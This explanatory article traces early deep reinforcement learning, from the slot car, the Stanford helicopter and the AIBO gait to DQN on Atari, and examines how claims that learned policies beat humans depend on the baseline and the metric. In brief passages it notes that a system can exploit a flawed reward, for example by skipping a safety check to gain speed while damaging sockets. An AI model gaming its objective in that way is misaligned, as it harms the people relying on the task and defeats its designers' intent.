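# Early deep reinforcement learning for robots, and whether learned policies can outperform people

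## Reinforcement learning, imitation and what counts as beating a human

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a computer improves at a task by trial and error, guided by a score for each attempt. Deep reinforcement learning adds a neural network with several layers, which makes it possible to learn from camera images and other raw sensor data. For a robot, training produces a policy, the rule that turns current sensor readings into motor commands.

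The first deep RL results date from about 2012 and 2013, when researchers trained systems to drive a toy slot car and to play Atari video games from images. The best-known early results on a robot came in 2015, with the PR2, a two-armed research machine at Berkeley. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, a 2024 survey, places most of the successes on physical robots in the five years before it appeared.

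Because an RL system learns from a score, and not only from human examples, it can in principle outperform the people who taught it. Several companies now say their robots have done so or soon will. Whether such a claim holds depends a good deal on which people the robot faced and what was measured.

### Observation, action, reward

In one of the four tasks in *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026), by Physical Intelligence, a company that develops general-purpose robot models, a robot arm has to push an Ethernet plug into its socket. Many times a second, the cameras and joint sensors produce an observation. The policy takes in the observation and outputs an action, here a small movement of the arm. The movement shifts the plug, and the sensors produce the next observation. Each attempt ends with a reward. In *RL Token*, the technical paper behind the experiment, Xu, Springenberg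 and colleagues had a human supervisor mark each attempt 1 for success or 0 for failure.

Training makes actions that tend to lead to a reward of 1 more likely, without anyone telling the arm which way to move. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) explain two difficulties with this in their textbook, *Principles of Robot Autonomy*. First, the arm has to try unfamiliar movements to find better ones, but it also has to use what already works, and every experiment on a physical robot takes time and causes wear. Second, the reward comes late, so if an attempt fails after 200 small movements, it is not obvious which of them caused the failure.

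A value function helps when the reward comes late, by estimating the total future reward to expect from a given situation. A plug aligned with the socket and one millimetre away has a much higher value than a plug lying on the table. A movement that raises the value was probably a good one, and training can credit it before the attempt ends.

Written out, the aim is to find the policy π that maximises

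J(π) = E[ Σ γ^t r_t ]

Here r_t is the reward at time step t, and Σ adds up the rewards over one attempt. E is the expected value, the average over many attempts. We average because the plug will not always start in the same place and the policy will not always succeed. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

The discount factor γ makes a faster success worth more, even though the supervisor enters the same reward of 1 for every success. If γ were 0.99, for example, a success after 66 time steps would count for 0.99^66, or about 0.52, while a success after 146 steps would count for about 0.23, less than half as much.

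### What a deep network adds

The formula doesn't specify how a policy turns a camera image into a movement. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues noted in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) that most earlier RL systems that worked from images relied on hand-crafted features. For the Ethernet plug, an engineer might have written code to find the edges of the socket and calculate how far away the plug is. RL would then have worked on those few numbers. If the code ignored something important, such as the tilt of the plug, no amount of practice could make up for it.

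A deep network takes raw pixels as input and learns the features along with the behaviour. Mnih and colleagues supplied only the screen images, the score, a signal for the end of the game and the set of possible moves. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on RL and games, treats this as the step to "end-to-end" learning and notes that it came one year after deep networks' breakthrough in image recognition. *End-to-End Training of Deep Visuomotor Policies* (Levine, Finn and colleagues, 2016), the journal version of the PR2 work, describes robot policies that map camera images directly to motor torques. Earlier methods often needed separate hand-built parts for perception, state estimation and low-level control.

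Reinforcement learning (RL) needs a lot of data. Mnih and colleagues trained on ten million frames, which is practical in a video game but much less so on a robot arm that somebody has to reset after each attempt. In the Ethernet experiment, fifteen minutes of robot data were enough because the researchers started from a vision-language-action model, a large pretrained network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. They left that network unchanged and used RL to train a far smaller one that adjusted the movements the large network proposed.

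### Copying people and programming by hand

Imitation learning replaces the reward with recorded demonstrations. A person does the task a number of times, usually by controlling the robot remotely (teleoperation). Behaviour cloning, the simplest form, uses ordinary supervised learning to push the policy's action for each recorded observation towards the one the person took. *LeRobot* (2026), a paper on an open-source library for robot learning, says that imitation learning reduces risky exploration and removes the need to design a reward. Rewards are hard to design, and Gammelli and colleagues warn that a system can exploit a reward function in ways its designer did not want.

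A characteristic failure of behaviour cloning is that errors build up. A small error moves the plug to a position that no demonstration covered. The policy has no example to copy there, so its next error is likely to be larger. One remedy is to let the robot run, have an expert supply the right action for the situations it reached, and train again on the enlarged dataset.

Xu and colleagues argue that the quality and coverage of the teleoperated data limit how well an imitation policy can do a given task. Reinforcement learning can exceed that limit because the reward also scores attempts that no demonstrator made.

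The older alternative is to program the robot. Engineers write a model of the machine and the rules it should follow, in the extreme case specifying an action for every possible situation. This works well where the engineers can also control the surroundings, as on a welding line, and less well where the surroundings vary. Learning can also produce better movements. Science News' *Reinforcement learning AI might bring humanoid robots to the real world* describes small soccer-playing humanoids that RL made more agile and resilient than traditional programming did. But a strong motor running a fixed program can move faster than a human hand, so a robot's win over a person is not by itself evidence for RL.

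### Four human yardsticks

A claim that a learned policy outperforms humans may compare it with the demonstrations in its own training data, a skilled teleoperator on the same robot, a person doing the task by hand, or the best human experts in a contest. Reports often shift between these baselines, which differ greatly.

Demonstrations are usually the easiest human benchmark to beat. In the Ethernet task, the RL policy's median attempt took 66 time steps, against 146 for the teleoperated demonstrations and 228 for the model before RL. Half of the policy's attempts were quicker than the fastest demonstration. The policy clearly beat its training data, but how impressive that is depends on how fast the demonstrators were trying to be. Moving faster than the demonstrations may not even require RL. *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior* (2026) changed the timing of recorded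 demonstrations before training an imitation policy on them, and in simulation that policy moved about 2.4 times as fast as one trained on the original timing.

Whether a robot is faster than its human demonstrations also depends on how they were recorded. In *TouchBridge* (2026), collecting a demonstration took 81.7 seconds by teleoperation and about a seventh of that when people used their own hands. Policies trained on the hand-recorded demonstrations succeeded almost as often as those trained on the teleoperated ones (72.5% against 77.5%). A robot twice as fast as the teleoperated demonstrations would still take about three and a half times as long as the hand-recorded ones.

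A skilled teleoperator who is trying to be quick makes a better test of learning. The person and the policy use the same arms and motors, so better hardware cannot explain the result. However, the person's speed also depends on the interface. *Failure-Aware Bimanual Teleoperation via Conservative Value Guided Assistance* (2026) timed a cup-handover task with four interfaces. The average was 60 seconds with the paper's own system, which assists the operator, and 77, 89 and 98 seconds with the others. A policy that needed 80 seconds would have beaten human teleoperation on two of the four. In the Ethernet case, the teleoperated times came from the demonstration data, so the same recordings served as both the demonstration and teleoperation benchmarks. Xu and colleagues describe the result as surpassing expert teleoperation speed, which is a fair description of that comparison, but an expert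 recording training data is not necessarily trying to be fast.

People are faster with their own hands than through a robot, but the gap varies widely. In *Towards Human-level Intelligence via Human-like Whole-Body Manipulation* (2025), an expert teleoperator took about 28% longer than a person working by hand on a simple tabletop task, and 41% longer on a task that involved opening two drawers, sorting four items into them and closing them. In the *Failure-Aware* experiments, picking up a pen took 31 seconds with the best teleoperation method and 7 seconds for the human baseline, apparently a person working by hand.

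Whether a policy outperforms people can depend on which human performance it is compared with. Suppose a policy for picking up a pen starts from 31-second demonstrations and practice cuts its time to 15 seconds. It is then twice as fast as both its training data and the best teleoperation, but it takes twice as long as a person who picks up the pen by hand. The Ethernet result also leaves open whether the policy outperforms a technician working by hand, since it was compared with teleoperation.

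On 17 May 2026, the American robotics company Figure staged a parcel-sorting match between its robots and an intern working by hand, which Imperatrice (2026) described in *« C’est la dernière fois qu’un humain gagnera »*. After ten hours, the intern had sorted 12,924 parcels and the robots 12,732, according to ForkLog's *Figure AI’s robots defeated by human in parcel sorting contest*. The intern was not a champion sorter, although the event looked like a championship.

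Contests against the best experts set the most demanding human standard, but the human and the robot usually no longer use the same hardware. Gil reported in *The Robots Beat Usain Bolt, Then Met Their Match* (2026) that two robots ran 100 metres in 9.39 and 9.47 seconds at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026, faster than Bolt's world record of 9.58. But the robots ran with motors and mechanical legs, and the times alone do not show how much of the margin, if any, came from learning.

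### Speed, reliability and breadth

The comparison also depends on the metric. Speed and success rate are the usual ones, and each can mislead without the other. *Mulligan* (2026), a paper on collecting data for robot learning, reports both completion time, which leaves out failed attempts, and throughput, which also counts the time lost on them. A policy that fails on all the difficult cases can still have an excellent completion time. If attempts that exceed a time limit count as failures, moving faster can raise the success rate without any gain in skill.

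Throughput, the number of successful completions per hour, combines success rate and speed. *SuperSuit* (2026) gives a formula equivalent to 3600 × p / τ, where p is the success rate and τ is the average length of an attempt in seconds, including resets and recovery. A policy that averages 20 seconds per attempt and succeeds 95% of the time completes 171 tasks an hour, while one that averages 15 seconds and succeeds 60% of the time completes 144. Throughput is a sensible measure as long as a failure only wastes time, but it overrates the faster policy if a failure breaks the connector.

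RL does not automatically strike the right balance between speed and reliability either, because the balance depends on the discount factor γ, which somebody has to choose. With γ at 0.99, a policy that succeeds in 66 steps half the time and otherwise fails scores about 0.26 on J(π), while one that always succeeds in 146 steps scores 0.23, so training would favor the unreliable policy. With γ at 0.999, the scores are about 0.47 and 0.86, and training would favor the reliable one.

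Success rates are uncertain because robot trials are slow and samples are small. Forty successes in forty attempts, a typical perfect score in the *Failure-Aware* experiments, are compatible with a true failure rate of about 7%. In the same experiments, the human baseline succeeded in 38 of 40 attempts at scooping soybeans.

Consistency, or whether performance holds up over hours and days, is a separate question. The parcel match is more favourable to the robots in this respect than the score suggests. The published averages, 2.79 seconds per parcel for the intern and 2.83 for the robot, are ten hours divided by each total. They include the intern's breaks, so between breaks the intern was working faster than 2.79 seconds per parcel. But the intern could not have kept up that pace for long, and would very probably have lost over a full week. The robot took the lead around the fifth hour,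 during a bathroom break, and the intern finished with blisters and a sore forearm, according to ProPakistani's *Human intern beats humanoid robot at its own game* (2026). A few days earlier, a group of Figure's robots had sorted almost 50,000 packages in nearly 40 hours with no reported failures, according to Jungco's *Figure Humanoid Robots Sort Packages Non-Stop in 24/7 Demo* (2026).

Contests test a robot's ability to handle varied situations less than any other ability. The two record-breaking sprinters in Beijing then crashed into a padded wall, as did most of the field, according to Randolph's *The humanoid robot ‘Olympics’ is as ridiculous as it is impressive*. Randolph cites the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who warns that when people see a machine do one thing well, they assume it has the general competence of a human who can do that thing. AsiaOne's *Robots can outrun humans, but can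 they plug in a cable?* (2026) called precision jobs such as connecting cables the real test. The Games had eight events for dexterous hands, including picking up beans with tweezers. In these work-style events, a robot generally earned only half credit if a person steered it remotely.

The Ethernet policy can plug in a cable, but it is also narrow. Physical Intelligence applied RL to the insertion, the short phase that demands the most precision, and the policy's advantage over teleoperators is in that phase. The robot takes 50 actions a second, so the median attempt of 66 steps lasts about 1.3 seconds.

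## Why trial and error can surpass a demonstrator: the Stanford helicopter

Suppose an operator always pauses briefly before pushing a plug into its socket. Behaviour cloning treats skipping the pause as a mistake, while reinforcement learning (RL) keeps the pause only if it leads to more reward. Companies that now promise to improve their robots through practice rely on this reasoning, but it long predates them. A group at Stanford gave it an early test with a model helicopter between about 2006 and 2010.

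### How a copy's errors add up

A perfect copy would do exactly as well as the demonstrator. Actual copies usually do worse, and Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much worse they can get. Take a task of T time steps, each of which costs between 0 and 1 (say, 1 for every step the robot spends off course). In the situations that the demonstrator reached, the copy chooses a different action with probability ε. Its expected total cost C can then exceed the demonstrator's by as much as T²ε:

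C(copy) ≤ C(demonstrator) + T²ε

The copy could depart from the demonstrator at any of T steps, so the probability that it does so at least once is at most Tε. After that, it may face situations that no demonstration covered, where its error rate could be far higher than ε. In the worst case, it incurs the maximum loss at every remaining step, for a total of at most T. Multiplying Tε by T gives the bound.

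With 200 steps and one error per thousand steps, the extra cost could reach 40, out of a maximum of 200. Doubling the task to 400 steps raises the bound to 160. If each error added a cost of 1 and had no further consequences, the extra cost would be only 0.2 for the short task and 0.4 for the long one.

Most copies won't do this badly, but on some problems mistakes do grow quadratically. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the item before. In training, the program sees the correct previous item, but in use it sees only its own last prediction. For 200 predictions and an error rate of one in a thousand, their formula gives about 18 mistakes.

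Their remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), is the method described earlier, in which an expert corrects the policy in the situations it reached. The extra cost is then roughly uTε, where u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. A driver who has drifted towards the verge can steer back within a second or so, so u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. If a wrong action knocks the part off the table, u may be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than for plain cloning.

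More recent theory, cited by Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, is a 2024 analysis by Foster and colleagues. It found that the gap between plain cloning and interactive correction disappears if the learner can represent the expert's policy accurately. Cloning still has problems when the learner's network is too small to do that. For such cases, Viano and colleagues combined expert corrections with an estimated value function, so the learner doesn't have to reproduce every habit of the expert as long as it can represent how much each action is worth. On simulated control tasks, the combination did better than methods that used only one of the two, especially with networks much smaller than the expert's.

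Even when ε is zero, both bounds guarantee only that the copy does as well as the demonstrator. They allow it to do better, but nothing in the training encourages that. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, observed that the earlier interactive methods didn't use information about the cost of actions, and proposed one that does.

### When a policy beats its demonstrator

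A result known as the performance difference lemma gives the exact condition for doing better. It uses two quantities. V(s) is the total future reward to expect if the demonstrator carries on from situation s. Q(s, a) is the reward to expect if the robot first takes action a and the demonstrator then takes over. The difference between them is the advantage of the action:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

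A positive advantage means that the action is better than what the demonstrator would do there on average. For a new policy π and a demonstrator D, the lemma is

J(π) − J(D) = E_π[ Σ γ^t A(s_t, a_t) ]

where J is the expected discounted reward from the previous section and E_π averages over attempts by the new policy. Viano and colleagues credit the lemma to Howard (1960) and to Kakade and Langford (2002). In words, the policy beats the demonstrator if, in the situations it gets into itself, its actions are on average better than the demonstrator's, judged by the demonstrator's own value function.

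This follows from an argument Ross and colleagues use, in which the new policy controls the first k steps of an attempt and the demonstrator controls the rest. When k is zero, the expected score is the demonstrator's. Moving the handover one step later gives the new policy one more action, at step t, so the expected score changes by the average advantage of that action, discounted by γ^t. Once the new policy controls every step, the total change is the sum of these discounted advantages.

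Suppose the operator with the plug pauses for 40 time steps, then pushes for 10, and the plug always goes in. With γ at 0.99, the value at the start of the pause is 0.99^50, or about 0.61. If the robot starts pushing at once and the operator finishes the movement, the value is 0.99^10, or about 0.90, so pushing at once has an advantage of about 0.30. A policy that pushes at once and otherwise copies the operator will score higher than the operator, even though no demonstration shows an immediate push.

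The average is taken over the situations the new policy reaches, so a policy may look better than the demonstrator in every familiar situation and still do worse overall, because its new actions lead to unfamiliar ones. *Muesli* (2021), a paper on policy optimisation, describes this as one way performance can drop, and notes that the risk stays small if the new policy stays close to the old one. Improving in many small steps is therefore safer than making one large change.

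The gain can be substantial in practical terms. Imagine an operator who takes 10 seconds per attempt and succeeds 90% of the time. That is a throughput of 324 successes an hour. A cloned policy works at the same pace but is a little less reliable, at 85%, and manages 306. RL then removes a 2-second pause and raises the success rate to 95%:

3600 × 0.95 / 8 ≈ 428 successes an hour

That is 32% more than the operator, assuming failed attempts take as long as successful ones. Most of the gain comes from speed. Removing the pause alone would give 405 an hour, while improving the success rate alone would give 342.

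### What the argument takes for granted

The lemma is an identity, so it holds for any policy, but the search for a policy with a positive average advantage can still fail.

The reward has to measure the real goal. If the plug policy gets a reward of 1 for every success, with no discount and no time penalty, pushing at once has an advantage of zero over pausing, and the policy may well keep the pause. The opposite mistake, rewarding speed but ignoring damage, is more worrying. If the operator paused to check for a bent pin, a reward based only on whether the plug is in the socket and how quickly it got there could train the policy to skip the check. The policy would then beat the operator on throughput while damaging sockets.

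The robot also has to try things the demonstrator didn't do. If an operator pauses every time, there is no data on what happens without the pause. Trying this with a plug takes a few seconds and might break a connector, but experimenting with a helicopter is more dangerous. In *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight*, Abbeel, Coates and colleagues (2006) rejected the leading exploration algorithms of the time, which deliberately seek out poorly understood situations, because they would invariably have led to crashes.

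Value estimates have to be fairly accurate, too. The learner has to estimate Q(s, a) from data, and it then favors the actions with the highest estimates, which tend to be overestimates. Suppose ten actions are equally good and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors. The highest estimate will be too high by about 1.5 standard deviations on average, so one action will look clearly better than the rest when it isn't. According to *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025), when a learner approximates the value function, estimation errors can make training oscillate or diverge, even with unlimited data.

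Another way to outperform a demonstrator, besides RL, is to filter the demonstrations before training. If an operator succeeds 90% of the time, deleting the failed attempts leaves only successes for the policy to copy. Keeping only the fastest half of those would also make the policy faster.

Averaging can help too. If the operator's hand strays to the left in one demonstration and to the right in another, a policy trained on both may steer between them. Averaging reduces independent errors by the square root of the number of demonstrations, so with five demonstrations about 45% of the error remains. However, averaging doesn't remove a habit shared by all the demonstrations, such as the pause, and filtering can only select from what the operator did at least once. Changing the timing of the recordings, as in the earlier retiming experiment, could shorten the pause without any RL. It is therefore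 not very surprising when an imitation policy outperforms the operator's average demonstration. Outperforming the operator's best demonstration is harder, and a comparison with the average doesn't test it.

### What the pilot meant to fly

The Stanford group, which included Pieter Abbeel, Adam Coates and Andrew Ng, used filtering, a sophisticated form of averaging, and optimisation rather than deep RL. Its aircraft were radio-controlled competition models about 1.4 metres long that weighed about five kilograms. Live Science's *Robot Helicopter Teaches Itself How to Fly* identifies the human expert, Garett Oku, as a radio-control pilot.

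In the 2006 work, the group wrote out the desired path of each manoeuvre by hand. The reward had 24 terms, for things such as abrupt control inputs and errors in position, speed and orientation, and the group had to choose a weight for each. They first tried inverse reinforcement learning, an algorithm that infers the weights from a pilot's flying, but its intermediate weights were often unsafe to fly. So they adjusted the weights themselves by comparing the helicopter's flying with the pilot's. The helicopter completed flips and rolls, at what the group later called novice level.

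Writing out the path was the weak point, because although a flip is easy to describe loosely, the computer needs a position, speed and orientation for every moment, and the helicopter must be physically able to fly the whole sequence. The group's hand-written paths failed repeatedly for the tic-toc, in which the helicopter swings back and forth with its tail towards the ground, like an upside-down pendulum.

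Coates, Abbeel and Ng (2008), in *Learning for Control from Multiple Demonstrations*, took the target flight path from the pilot's demonstrations instead. A good pilot rarely flies a manoeuvre perfectly but makes different errors each time, so several flights together contain information about the manoeuvre the pilot intended. Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010), in *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning*, describe the full procedure. Oku flew each manoeuvre about ten times, and the group typically kept the best five or so.

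A plain average of the five flights would not have worked. Oku flew some parts faster in one flight than in another, so the same second on the clock could fall at different points of a loop. The average of several flyable paths may also be a path that no helicopter can fly. The group therefore treated each flight as a noisy recording, stretched or squeezed in time, of a single intended path that nobody had observed. Their algorithm alternates between two calculations until the answer settles:

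- Given the current alignment in time, it estimates the most likely intended path, which has to be roughly consistent with a model of how the helicopter moves.
- Given that path, it shifts the timing of each flight to fit it better, using a technique from speech recognition called dynamic time warping.

Two additions improved the estimate. One allowed for slow drift, since even an expert finds it hard to keep a tumbling helicopter over the same spot. The other supplied the kind of advice a novice pilot would get, such as that a flip should stay in place and a loop should lie in a vertical plane. The inferred loops were rounder and more regular than the ones Oku had flown, although no one had specified that loops should be round.

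### Learning the physics and optimising control

To follow the path, the computer needed to predict how the helicopter would respond to its controls. A model learned from 20 minutes of ordinary flying was good enough for hovering, but in aerobatics its predictions of vertical acceleration were off by up to three times the acceleration of gravity. Abbeel and colleagues attributed these errors mainly to factors the model left out, above all the air the helicopter itself sets in motion.

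The group could not measure that airflow, but they could account for it using the aligned flights. Each time the helicopter reaches the same point in a manoeuvre, it has just made much the same movements, so the air around it should be in a similar state. The group therefore learned a separate correction for each moment of the manoeuvre, giving most weight to data from within a second or two of it. The resulting model was accurate along that one path, and it did not need to be accurate elsewhere.

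The reward was then simply a penalty that grew as the helicopter strayed further from the intended path. Before a flight, an optimal-control algorithm computed the best control inputs under the learned model and a "cost-to-go" for every moment, which is a value function with the sign reversed. During the flight, the computer replanned the next two seconds 20 times a second, using the cost-to-go to account for everything after that.

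This involved very little trial and error. The computer searched inside the model, and every real flight was an attempt to fly as well as possible, but each flight also supplied data for correcting the model. On the first autonomous run of an airshow of about a dozen manoeuvres, the helicopter was off its path by 3.29 metres (root mean square). After the group fed the flight data back into the model, the error fell to 1.75 metres.

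### Did the helicopter fly better than the pilot?

Coates and colleagues reported in 2008 that the helicopter had outperformed its pilot's demonstrations in every case. The 2010 paper makes a slightly weaker claim, that the controllers were equal to the pilot and often better. The helicopter flew the tic-toc on the first attempt, although the hand-written paths for it had failed. The group also recorded 25 landings with the engine off, an emergency procedure that no computer had flown before, and none damaged the helicopter.

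The evidence that the controller outperformed Oku is weaker than these results suggest. The clearest figures compare it with the group's own earlier controller. During rolls, the new controller's spread in position was about 2.3 metres, against 4.6 for the earlier one. The comparison with Oku relies on plots, which show the autonomous flights keeping closer to the intended path than his do. This measure favours the controller, because following that path was its only task. Oku's own opinion carries more weight. He agreed that the controller flew better than he could in his demonstrations, but he was only one judge, and he wasn't independent, since he built and flew the helicopters.

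Oku and the computer flew the same kind of helicopter, and the computer sent its commands through the pilot's transmitter, so stronger motors can't explain the difference. But the computer received 333 readings a second from an onboard orientation sensor, plus position measurements from cameras on the ground, while Oku flew by eye. These measurements probably account for some of the computer's steadiness, but the experiments don't show how much.

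Oku was also far more versatile. According to a remark in the Live Science article, he can fly aerobatics on helicopters he has never seen before. The controller needed new demonstrations for most new manoeuvres, although the group estimated that it could teach one in under an hour. The main exception was "chaos", in which the helicopter flips repeatedly while spinning fast around its vertical axis. Oku demonstrated only ordinary flips for it. The manoeuvre came more from redesign than from learning, because the engineers changed the controller to ignore which way the nose was pointing and then added the spin, at 320 degrees a second.

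The helicopter supports a limited version of the argument that trial and error can surpass a demonstrator. The learned system flew the maneuvers better than the pilot, Oku, at least in his own judgement. But its reward measured closeness to what he had meant to fly, so it could not discover a better loop than the one he intended. Discovering one would require a reward based on the task itself.

### A faster walk for a robot dog

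In soccer matches between teams of Sony's AIBO, a small four-legged robot, faster walkers had a clear edge, so walking speed could serve as the score for learning. Kohl and Stone (2004), in *Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning for Fast Quadrupedal Locomotion*, described the walk with 12 numbers, such as the height and length of the path each foot follows, and rewarded forward speed alone. Three robots walked back and forth between landmarks and timed themselves. In each round they tried 15 random variations on the current gait, three times each, and the program then moved each of the 12 numbers in the direction associated with higher speeds.

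After 23 rounds, about a thousand crossings and three hours, the robots walked at 291 millimetres per second. The same team's best hand-tuned gait had reached 245, and the best from any team 254. Engineers had tuned those gaits on the same kind of robot, so its motors don't explain the difference. It is less clear how much of the lead over other teams came from the learning algorithm, because each team had written its own walking software. Kohl and Stone's slides, *Machine Learning for Fast Quadrupedal Locomotion*, also list a faster learned gait from another team, at 296.

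The search needed some human tuning to get started, but too much tuning limited how far it could improve. Random starting settings made the robots thrash about and break down. A finely hand-tuned gait was a safe place to start, but the search got stuck near it and reached only 260. The record came from a search that started with a gait someone had tuned only roughly.

The winning gait also contradicted the designers' assumption that a good trot would always keep two feet on the ground, with each foot down half the time. The learned settings had each foot down only 43% of the time, so all four feet were meant to be in the air for about a seventh of every stride. Kohl and Stone thought they probably would not have found such settings by hand.

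## The first deep reinforcement learning results: a slot car and Atari games

The Stanford helicopter received its position and orientation as numbers, and Kohl and Stone described a robot's walk with 12 settings they had chosen themselves. Around 2012, researchers began using camera or screen images instead, and let training determine which parts of the image mattered.

### Learning the throttle from a camera

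A slot car is a toy racing car that follows a groove in its track. The player controls only the speed, with a hand-held throttle, and the car flies off the track if it enters a curve too fast. In *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning on Raw Visual Input Data in a Real World Application* (2012), Sascha Lange, Martin Riedmiller and Arne Voigtländer had a computer learn to drive one from camera images. Nobody told the program which pixels were the car or where the curves were.

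Raw images contained too many numbers for the RL methods of the time, so the group first compressed them with an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a narrow middle layer. The network can rebuild the picture from the few numbers in that layer only if they capture what changes from one picture to the next. On a slot-car track, that is mainly the car's position. After training, the half of the network that rebuilds the picture is no longer needed, and the numbers in the middle layer serve as the description of the situation.

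To learn the throttle, the group used fitted Q-iteration. Riedmiller had introduced a neural-network version in *Neural Fitted Q Iteration* in 2005. The method estimates Q(s, a), here the total future reward to expect if the program takes action a in situation s and then acts as well as possible. (In the previous section, the demonstrator took over after the action.) The program stores each experience as a situation, an action, a reward r and the next situation s′. For every stored experience, it then calculates a target:

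y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

The program uses its current estimates to find the maximum over the actions a′ available in the next situation. It trains a network to output these targets, uses that network to calculate new targets, and repeats.

Each pass carries information about a reward back by one time step. If the car flies off in a curve, the first pass lowers the value of full throttle just before the crash. The next pass lowers the value of the action that led there, and after several passes the policy slows the car before the curve. Because the program reuses its stored experience in every pass, it needs fewer laps on the real track.

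Lange and colleagues reported that an experienced human player could hardly beat the resulting policy. The comparison is fair in one respect, since the person and the program had the same motor and the same single control. But "hardly" means the human may sometimes have won, and "experienced" is a vague measure of skill. The task is also very forgiving for a physical task, because the track never changes and the only consequence of a crash is the time it takes to put the car back.

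The autoencoder learns to rebuild the whole image, including details that don't matter for driving. A shadow moving across the track changes more pixels than a small car does, so the few numbers in the middle of the network could end up describing the shadow. Mnih and colleagues, at the London company DeepMind, saw this as a reason to train a single network to estimate the value of each action directly from the pixels. Riedmiller was a co-author, and his web page *data efficient rl* presents the earlier work as part of the same line of research.

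### How the deep Q-network learns

DeepMind's system, the deep Q-network (DQN), takes the last four screen images, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels and converted to grey, and estimates Q for every possible joystick action. It needs several images because a single one doesn't show which way a ball is moving. It usually picks the action with the highest estimate. To gather experience with other actions, it picks every action at random at the start of training and 10% of them at random later on.

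In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Suppose the network values moving left at 2.0. The program moves left and the ball breaks a brick, for a reward of 1. For the next screen, the network's estimates are 1.5 for moving left, 2.2 for staying put and 1.8 for moving right. With γ at 0.99, the target is

y = 1 + 0.99 × 2.2 = 3.178

The old estimate was therefore 1.178 too low. A program that kept its estimates in a table might correct a tenth of the error, changing the entry to about 2.118. Atari games have far too many possible screens for a table, so DQN slightly adjusts the weights of its network to reduce the squared error. This also changes the estimates for similar screens, which lets the program play from positions it has never seen.

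But it also makes training unstable. Successive screens look almost the same, so an adjustment that raises the 2.0 estimate will probably raise the 2.2 estimate as well. If the 2.2 becomes 2.3, the target rises to 3.277, and it keeps moving away as the 2.0 estimate is adjusted toward it. The 2015 version of DQN therefore calculated its targets with a second copy of the network, the target network, which stayed frozen for 10,000 steps at a time. In the example, the target would remain at 3.178 until the copy was next updated.

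The other safeguard is experience replay. DQN stores its most recent million experiences and trains on random batches of 32. If it trained on the newest frames in order, a policy that had begun to favour moving left would produce training data mostly from the left side of the screen, and DQN could get worse at playing on the right. Fitted Q-iteration also reuses old experience, but it goes through the whole collection every time, which takes a lot of computation with millions of images. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* reported that performance dropped severely without replay.

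### Three wins in seven games, then 23 in 49

The 2013 paper tested DQN on seven games with the same network and, with one exception, the same settings. DQN normally received every fourth frame, but the lasers in Space Invaders blink at a rate that made them invisible in those frames, so the researchers used every third frame for that game. The human scores are an expert player's median after about two hours on each game.

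| Game | Random play | DQN, average | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.2 | 168 | 31 |
| Enduro | 0 | 470 | 368 |
| Pong | −20.4 | 20 | −3 |
| Beam Rider | 354 | 4,092 | 7,456 |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 581 | 3,690 |
| Q\*bert | 157 | 1,952 | 18,900 |
| Seaquest | 110 | 1,705 | 28,010 |

DQN outscored the expert at Breakout, Enduro and Pong. The Pong score is the player's points minus the opponent's, so the expert's typical score of −3 was a three-point loss to the console's built-in opponent.

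The enlarged study, *Human-level Control through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, appeared in *Nature* in February 2015. It covered 49 games, with 200 million frames of training on each instead of ten million. This time the human was a professional games tester, who had about two hours of practice per game and played without sound. To compare games with very different scoring, the researchers used a normalised score:

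100 × (DQN − random play) / (tester − random play)

A score of 100% means that DQN did as well as the tester. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) reprints the scores for all 49 games, and DQN beat the tester in 23 of them. It scored at least 75% in six more. The *Nature* paper bases its claim of human-level play on that 75% threshold, which DQN met in 29 games.

The largest percentages reflect the tester's weak play more than DQN's skill. In Video Pinball, DQN scored 42,684 points, the tester 17,298, and random button presses 16,257. DQN's score came to 2,539% because its lead over random play was divided by the tester's lead of only 1,041 points.

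Some of DQN's wins also depended on which human it was compared with. In Space Invaders, DQN's 1,976 points beat the tester's 1,652, but the expert in the 2013 paper had scored 3,690. In Beam Rider, DQN's 6,846 again fell between the tester's 5,775 and the earlier expert's 7,456. The two studies did not use identical rules, so these comparisons are rough.

### The tester and the world record

A tester with two hours of practice scores far below the best human players. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde collected the world records for 58 games in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019). On the scale where the tester scores 100%, the median record was about 4,400%. Rainbow, a successor to DQN that combined six improvements, had a median of about 200% on that scale. On a scale where the world record is 100%, Rainbow's median was about 4%, and it beat the record in only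 two games.

The time limit on play seems to explain little of the gap between the program's scores and the human records. Researchers usually stopped the program after 30 minutes, while record holders play for several hours. When Toromanoff and colleagues removed the limit and tightened some other rules, Rainbow beat three records, but its median score was still below 3%.

A program could also score well by repeating a memorised sequence of moves, because the Atari emulator has no randomness of its own and the same joystick moves always lead to the same screens. To try to prevent this, the *Nature* evaluation had the program do nothing for a random short period at the start. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* used a harder test, with 100 starting points per game taken from a human expert's play and a time limit of 30 minutes. On this test, DQN's median score fell from 93.5%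 to 47.5%, and the number of games in which it outscored the human fell from 23 to 15.

Memorisation is probably only part of the explanation. DQN also tended to overestimate action values, the problem described in the previous section, because its targets use the highest estimate. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, its scores fell as the estimates grew. The paper's remedy, Double DQN, uses one network to choose the best next action and the other to estimate its value. That change alone raised the median in the harder test to 88.4%.

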